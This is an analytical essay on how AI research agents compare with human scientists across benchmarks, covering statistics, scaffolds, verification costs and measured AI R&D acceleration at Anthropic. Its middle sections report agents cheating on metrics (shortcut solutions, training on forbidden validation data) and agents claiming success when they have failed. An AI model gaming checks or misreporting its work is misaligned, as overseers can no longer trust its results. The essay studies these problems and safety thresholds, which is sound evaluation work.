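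The announcement reports no human attempts, so the 30% is not evidence that scientists are ahead. Practising scientists contributed the workflows, which suggests that somebody can do each one, but this doesn't show how long their colleagues would need or how often they would fail. The reviewers calibrated the tasks against Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which may also have lowered those two models' scores relative to other models.

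Small tests leave a lot to chance. Take one with 20 tasks, the size of LabBench, in which an agent passes eight. Its score is 40%, and the standard error is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 20) ≈ 0.11

so the 95% margin is about 21 points either way. The agent's true pass rate on tasks of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 61%.

A 15-point gap between two agents on a 20-task test could be due to chance. Suppose the first agent passes 8 tasks and the second passes 11. They have the same result on 15 tasks, and of the other five, the second agent alone passes four and the first alone passes one. If each of those five were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would happen 37.5% of the time.

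Repeating each task narrows the margin of error less than adding new tasks. Suppose five-eighths of the variation in results comes from differences between tasks and the rest from luck in each run. Running all 20 tasks six times would narrow the margin only from 21 points to 18, whereas running 80 tasks once would narrow it to 11. TasteVal has this problem because it has only eight tasks, usually with six runs each.

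Splitting a task into many criteria doesn't solve the problem either, because one wrong choice can fail several of them together, as on LabBench.

The 45-point gap in PaperArena and the majority of problems that Claude won in REE are both much too large to be due to this kind of chance. Most rankings among leading agents are less certain.

### Unequal budgets

In most of the tests, people had the larger budget. The scientists behind published results had no time limit. Even in TasteVal, where the time limits were equal, an expert attempt cost about 32 times as much as a run of Claude Opus 5.5. Unequal budgets therefore can't explain why the agents won in REE and TasteVal. They may explain some of the agents' losses, especially on NatureBench, where agents had only four hours to develop a method.

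An agent's costs also depend on details unrelated to its ability. In preliminary experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn cut the fees for the model directing the research about fivefold by making better use of stored text, with no difference in performance. A minor software change could therefore shift a per-dollar comparison severalfold.

Extra money doesn't help an agent that stops early, as both agents in the shadow evaluation did. For agents that keep improving, METR points out that a score at one fixed budget is less informative than the curve of score against spending.

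### Model judges

Random marking errors make the gap between people and agents look smaller. Suppose a judge passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 5% of right ones. A person who is right 80% of the time would score 78%, and an agent that is right 40% of the time would score 44%. The measured gap would be 34 points instead of 40.

PaperArena's judge made far fewer mistakes than this because most of the questions have short answers to check against. Judges are less reliable on long scientific arguments. EurekaBench's experts found several marks too generous, and in Into the Unknown the judge agreed with only 64% of the scientists' points about broader quality. If a judge systematically gives higher marks to confident prose, or to text written in its own style, the error can favour either side and doesn't average out over more tasks.

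### Contamination

Contamination raises agents' scores, and the risk is highest where the human reference is already public. TasteVal's secret tasks and First Proof's unpublished theorems largely avoid this risk. *NatureBench* blocked web search, but models may have seen its source papers in training. The best agent still matched fewer than half of those papers' results, so any such exposure wasn't enough to put it ahead of the human scientists.

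METR (2026) describes a dilemma in choosing a starting point for the speedrun, and it applies to other tests that start from a public record. If the starting point is too old, the models' training data may include the improvements that came later. If it is too recent, the code may already include improvements that earlier agents found, which leaves fewer for the next agent. METR also couldn't rule out that OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models on the speedrun itself, because neither company has said whether it did.

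An agent's knowledge of the literature isn't always an unfair advantage. The best programs in REE mostly combined known methods, and a scientist improving the same program would read the same papers. But this knowledge becomes a problem when someone presents the result as evidence that agents can invent methods.

### Cheating on the metric

An agent that can see its score may find ways to raise it without doing the work, and the effect can be large. NatureBench's judge threw out 13 of GPT-5.5's solutions for relying on shortcuts. If all 13 had otherwise counted as matching the paper, the share of its solutions that matched would have risen from 44% to 59%, higher than every other agent's official score.

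In TasteVal, an auditing agent read the full record of every run, and Jaffe and Sherburn checked each submission it flagged. Training on the validation data, which every task forbids, made up a third of the violations. The auditor flagged none of the final submissions from Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.0, so cheating probably doesn't explain the leading models' scores there. But the auditor was itself Opus 5.5 and could have missed tricks it would also use.

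### The scaffold

The clearest evidence of how much a scaffold can matter comes from outside science. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of turn-based puzzle games whose rules and goals the player must discover. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with a human reference. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public took part, and the reference for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it.

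ARC Prize tests models in two scaffolds. In the standard one, a model carries only its own notes from one move to the next. The other, called a provider adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and summarises the history when it gets too long.

| Model | Standard scaffold | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

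ARC Prize's *Results* (17 November 2026) reports the 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the lower figure and places Claude Fable 5.2 first in the standard scaffold, with 81.2%. So which model does best also depends on the scaffold.

The scaffold can affect a model's score more than the reasoning setting does. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning set to "none", 34 points higher than in the standard scaffold at the highest reasoning setting.

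OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that an earlier model did badly because ARC Prize's scaffold discarded its reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew long. Retaining the reasoning and summarising the history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but it uses these same settings in its own products.

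OpenAI also estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore scored about 10 points below the average tester and 62 points below a full score. A reference based only on people who finished each level leaves out everyone who got stuck.

A common scaffold shows how models compare under the same conditions, and a developer's own shows what its model can do in practice. Both are useful, but comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, to scores from different scaffolds. With the standard scaffold, the figures are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

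Scaffolds also changed the gap between models in AppSci-Bench. Its score takes the worst result on each test item across three independent builds and averages these results, so it rewards reliability. GPT-5.5 scored 11.9% in Srivastava and colleagues' scaffold and 33.3% in OpenAI's Codex. Claude Opus 5 gained much less in its developer's scaffold, rising from 55.7% to 59.1%. The developers' scaffolds didn't enforce the same budget limits, so not all of GPT-5.5's gain can be credited to better design.

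The effect of the scaffold isn't always large. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists the model Kimi K3 in two scaffolds, with best results of 2,930 and 2,974 steps. Two runs in the same scaffold can easily differ by that much. In TasteVal, too, Opus 4.8 did about as well when it wrote its own code as when a separate agent wrote it.

A poor scaffold keeps an agent from showing its full ability, so it can exaggerate a human lead but can't explain an agent's win. A model may also do less than it can by refusing a task. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of TasteVal's eight tasks, though Jaffe and Sherburn treated those refusals as missing data, not as failures.

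### Results that are already old

PaperArena's best agent was about ten months old when *Nature* published its headline. How much models improve in ten months depends on the measure. If TasteVal's recent trend continued, the leading models' compute multiplier, which doubles every three months, would grow about tenfold in that time, while their performance multiplier, which compares final scores, would rise by about 60%. Those trends come from machine-learning experiments and may not apply to questions about papers, but First Proof's best score also rose from six to nine in four months, on a new set of problems.

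Publication delay mostly affects the results in which humans won. Newer models may have erased a human lead by the time anyone reads about it, but they are unlikely to reverse a result in which agents won. The human leads in PaperArena and in RE-Bench at 32 hours most need retesting with current models.

### What a sound test would report

Published recommendations already cover most of these problems. *BetterBench* (2024), a checklist for AI benchmarks, gives full marks on this point only if developers state a human score and explain how they measured it, including whether the people were average or expert. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) goes further and recommends reporting each person's results. Readers could then calculate the average, the best score and the spread, so the headline result would no longer depend on which figure researchers chose to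 report.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI system. It also proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample suits a test of general ability, but a test of scientific work needs specialists. Including some from neighbouring fields would also help, since PaperArena's result might have been different with chemists.

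People and agents should know their budget and the scoring rule before they start, as METR advises. The reported cost should include experiments as well as wages and model fees. *STREAM (ChemBio)* also recommends reporting the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty, the exact model version and how well an automatic marker agrees with human ones. It was written for chemical and biological tests, but these items apply to other tests too. The uncertainty should cover the choice of people as well as tasks, which TasteVal's published intervals don't. For scaffolds, ARC Prize's new policy of publishing both scores with clear labels is a good example to follow.

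Cost is the main obstacle. ARC Prize could test hundreds of people because it recruited from the general public and paid $115 for a 90-minute session. Having five specialists attempt each of 20 open-ended tasks would cost about $912,000 at TasteVal's average of $9,123 per expert attempt, compared with $28,000 for the same number of runs by Opus 5.5. A much smaller trial would still fill the largest gap in the table. Five researchers could each spend six days on one of the shadow evaluation's questions, and reviewers could then grade their papers alongside an agent's without knowing which was which.

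## What the gap means for automating research

Agents now lead on many tasks that a program can score, while people probably still do better at choosing questions and explaining results. How much agents can speed up research depends on how a project's time is split between these kinds of work. Once agents finish their part quickly, the work left to people takes up most of the time.

### The bottleneck formula

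Suppose agents make a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before. The whole project then becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Programmers know this as Amdahl's law.

If agents take over 80 days of coding and analysis in a 100-day project and work 20 times as fast, that part takes four days. The 20 days spent choosing the question, planning experiments and interpreting results don't change. The whole project then takes 24 days, so it is about 4.2 times as fast.

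Even if the agents did their part instantly, the project would still take 20 days. The table gives the overall speed-up for other cases.

| Share of the work that agents speed up | 5 times faster | 20 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 95% | 4.2 | 10.3 | 20 |

Speeding up 95% of the work fivefold helps as much as speeding up 80% of it twentyfold. The overall speedup therefore depends heavily on whether agents can do the last few kinds of work. Laboratory scientists spend a lot of their time on physical experiments. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory.

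### Two objections

The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but they can shift towards work that agents speed up. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, finds evidence of this in a figure from Anthropic, whose contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If they used to spend half their time coding, and their other work were a strict bottleneck, they could have used at most twice as much code.

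Kwa instead multiplies the two inputs, so that more of one can partly make up for less of the other:

research output = code<sup>β</sup> × other work<sup>1−β</sup>

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. If β is one half and researchers produce eight times as much code, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. The bottleneck formula gives a factor of only about 1.8 when half of the work becomes eight times faster. The difference could come, for example, from a researcher running eight quick analyses instead of spending a day deciding which one to run.

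Lines of code are a poor measure of research, though. AI may write longer code for the same job, and people may ask it for code they would not have bothered to write themselves. Kwa gives the example, from METR, of redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single check. METR (2026) warns that in its own survey of AI use, such extra tasks also inflate people's estimates of how much faster they work. If AI's code is 1.8 times as long as it needs to be, Kwa's estimate falls to about 2. Kwa settles on about 2.5, but some colleagues dispute the assumptions.

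The other objection is that the share of work left to people can shrink. If agents learned to do 15 of the 20 days' work left to people in the example, the overall speed-up would rise from 4.2 times to 10.3 times. TasteVal suggests that people's share is shrinking in one part of machine-learning research, designing experiments for a given problem.

The evidence from whole projects is less favourable to agents. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe InnovationEval, a test from the research group Epoch AI. Agents had to discover a training method as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. In the paper's method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. This result covers a single method, so agents might do much better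 or worse on another.

### What it costs to check the work

Owen and Bye answer their own question in their subtitle: "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise." If agents often report success when they have failed, someone has to take time to check their work. In the 100-day example, ten days of checking would raise the total from 24 days to 34 and cut the speed-up from 4.2 times to 2.9 times.

Whether a task is worth delegating depends on how long the check takes and how often the agent succeeds. Suppose a scientist needs *T* hours to do a task by hand and *c* hours to check an agent's version, which is usable with probability *q*. When it isn't, the scientist does the task by hand. The average time is then

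*c* + (1 − *q*)*T*

so delegating saves time only if *c* is less than *qT*. For a ten-hour task, the averages are:

| Share of the agent's results that are usable | Six-minute check | Two-hour check | Five-hour check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 hours | 6 hours | 9 hours |
| 90% | 1.1 hours | 3 hours | 6 hours |

If checking takes five hours, the less reliable agent saves the scientist only one hour in ten. If it takes six minutes, the scientist can save more time than the table shows by rerunning the agent after each failure. At a 60% success rate, this takes 1.7 attempts on average, or ten minutes of checking. A mathematician with a formal proof is roughly in the six-minute case, while a biologist who must repeat an experiment is closer to the table's right-hand column or beyond it.

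Newer models may ease the problem. GPT-6 Astra did far better than Claude Opus 5 on the integrity checks in Into the Unknown, but a paper can pass those checks and still be useless. The calculation also assumes the scientist catches every error. A missed error can waste far more work than checking would have taken, especially if other people build on the result.

### Measured effects inside AI companies

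METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed outside evidence on how much AI speeds up real research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

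The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4, perhaps because the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

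Scripps News' summary in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omits the words "well-specified tasks". The omission matters because much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Models may not be improving twice as fast at the open-ended work on which agents still do badly.

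Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, although other causes probably mattered in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, this implies that it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% estimate.

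Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would imply for Anthropic's researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The argument has three steps:

1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more training compute. If better algorithms alone caused the doubling, progress on them must have become two to three times as fast.
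2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has sped up, it must have done so by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Each improvement is harder to find than the last, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough estimate is ten times.

Under the bottleneck formula, a tenfold gain is possible only if AI speeds up more than 90% of the researchers' work. This is hard to reconcile with agents' results on whole projects. The researchers may have shifted towards work that agents do well, or agents may be much more useful when a person directs them than when they work alone. The estimate may also be too high. Kwa uses a different rule for combining labour and computing, and finds that doubling the overall speed of research would take only a 3.5-fold gain in labour.

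Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, but people are bad at judging such gains. In an earlier METR trial, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those programmers were less used to AI than Anthropic's staff are, so the staff's estimate may not be off by as much or in the same direction.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, though one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing and organisational investment. But The News International's *Google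 DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that on 29 November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

Kavukcuoglu's remark is compatible with a steady index. If improvements keep getting harder to find, AI could contribute a lot and still only keep progress at its usual pace. The 88% figure may also explain why a speed-up might be hard to see. Suppose every code change takes the same amount of work, and agents do 12% of them instantly without speeding up the rest. The work as a whole would then go only 1.14 times as fast. The true gain is probably larger, since agents presumably help with many of the changes that people steer.

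Anthropic and Google DeepMind could also both be right, because Anthropic may use agents more effectively or its index may measure skills that have improved faster. METR's estimate includes unreleased models too. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old rate.

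### One-time gains or lasting acceleration

METR's comparison of agents with apple pickers implies that each new model brings a limited gain. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, express this as a formula. Agents can find only a share λ of the possible improvements, and people can find all of them. Let *x*<sub>H</sub> and *x*<sub>A</sub> be the spending on people and agents, and *r*<sub>H</sub> and *r*<sub>A</sub> the rates at which they find improvements. The share still to be found is

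λ exp(−*r*<sub>H</sub>*x*<sub>H</sub> − *r*<sub>A</sub>*x*<sub>A</sub>) + (1 − λ) exp(−*r*<sub>H</sub>*x*<sub>H</sub>)

The first term covers the improvements that agents can find, and the second covers those that only people can find. The second term stays the same no matter how much a company spends on agents.

Suppose an agent can find 60% of the improvements, and people find half of whatever is left each month. Once the agent has found all it can, 40% remain. People would have needed about 40 days to get that far. After that, they still find half of the remainder each month, so the agent saves 40 days once but doesn't change the pace.

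A model with a longer reach would bring another jump. If companies release models often enough, the jumps will look like smooth progress. They could become self-sustaining if each generation of agents improved the next by more than the previous generation had improved it. In one passage, Cunningham and Shetty put the value of a jump in March 2026 at about a week of professional work, and in another they put it at about a month, so their estimate is very rough.

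The model assumes that each agent's reach is fixed. Prime Intellect's August speedrun experiment is some evidence against a low limit, because Claude Fable 5 was still finding improvements after more than a week. TasteVal is evidence for some limit. Jaffe and Sherburn looked through about 1,600 experiments, including failed ones, from the AI models' best runs and found none with a component new to the literature. But newer AI models seem to reach further, since solutions that changed the structure of a known component were rare before GPT-5.6 Sol.

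Jaffe and Sherburn also used their results in the AI Futures Project's AI Futures Model, a forecasting model that predicts lasting acceleration. In this model, better research taste gets more progress out of the same computing, which produces better AI with better taste. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's settings imply that taste doubles about every 8 points on the ECI. Jaffe and Sherburn replaced this with 4.6 points, the recent rate for TasteVal's compute multiplier, and ran 10,000 simulations.

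| | Kokotajlo's settings | With TasteVal's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations in which better taste alone makes each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last | 51% | 88% |
| Probability of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |

The median arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, moves from the middle of 2030 to late 2028. The earlier date assumes that AI's taste in leading companies' research improves as fast as it does on TasteVal's eight small tasks. Research taste includes choosing problems, which TasteVal doesn't test, and if AI improves more slowly at that, the date is too early. Jaffe and Sherburn call the result a naive extrapolation, not a forecast.

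They also calculated how much the human share matters, using an economic model of when improvements in AI software could sustain themselves without more computing. If AI directs all of a laboratory's research, the improvements sustain themselves across most of the range of assumptions that the model's developers consider plausible. If a third of research spending still goes to people, this happens only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take up more than about 30% of spending.

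OpenAI's hundreds of mathematical results in October fit both accounts, since they could be a single jump in what agents can achieve or the start of a faster pace. Running the same agent on one problem for months would help test the first account, which predicts that the agent will stop making progress. Testing the second would take several generations of models, to see whether each speeds up work on the next.

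### Safety policies and early warning

AI companies' safety policies treat automated AI research as a capability to watch. According to Cotra, Anthropic's July 2026 policy sets its threshold at observed or expected progress twice as fast as the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than growth in computing or other inputs, is the cause.

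Anthropic came close to this threshold well before it said it had met it. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document, and that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

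In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, in an amended version of the filing, it said that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

No available measurement is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, since METR's interval for the best-known indicator runs from 1.5 to 2.8. A policy that required proof of a doubling could therefore take effect long after the doubling happened. A policy that also counts expected progress avoids this delay, but it leaves much to the company's judgement, and the public can't see most of the evidence.

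Comparisons between people and agents could give earlier notice, because a model has to be able to do a piece of research before it can speed up a company's progress. Results on tests of separate skills should change first. Signs would include a sharp rise in TasteVal's compute multiplier or a rise in METR's expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which agents match people. Strong results when the scoring method is hidden would be more telling, since researchers seldom have a reliable score to work towards. Companies could also publish how much of their work goes ahead without a person steering it, as Google DeepMind did for code.

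Tests of whole projects will probably give late warning, because agents may already have sped up most of the work that goes into a paper by the time they regularly write papers that satisfy every condition in Into the Unknown. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation, and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. InnovationEval should give somewhat earlier notice than a pass-or-fail test, because it would show a rise from 15% of the human gain to 50%.

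Measures of overall progress give the latest warning, since they need several new models to show that a trend has changed. METR published its assessment of Anthropic 13 months after the acceleration it describes began. Even a test of a separate skill can give a late warning if nobody runs it in time. TasteVal's faster trend dates from December 2025, but Jaffe and Sherburn published it in October 2026. Companies could shorten that delay by running such tests on their internal models before release.
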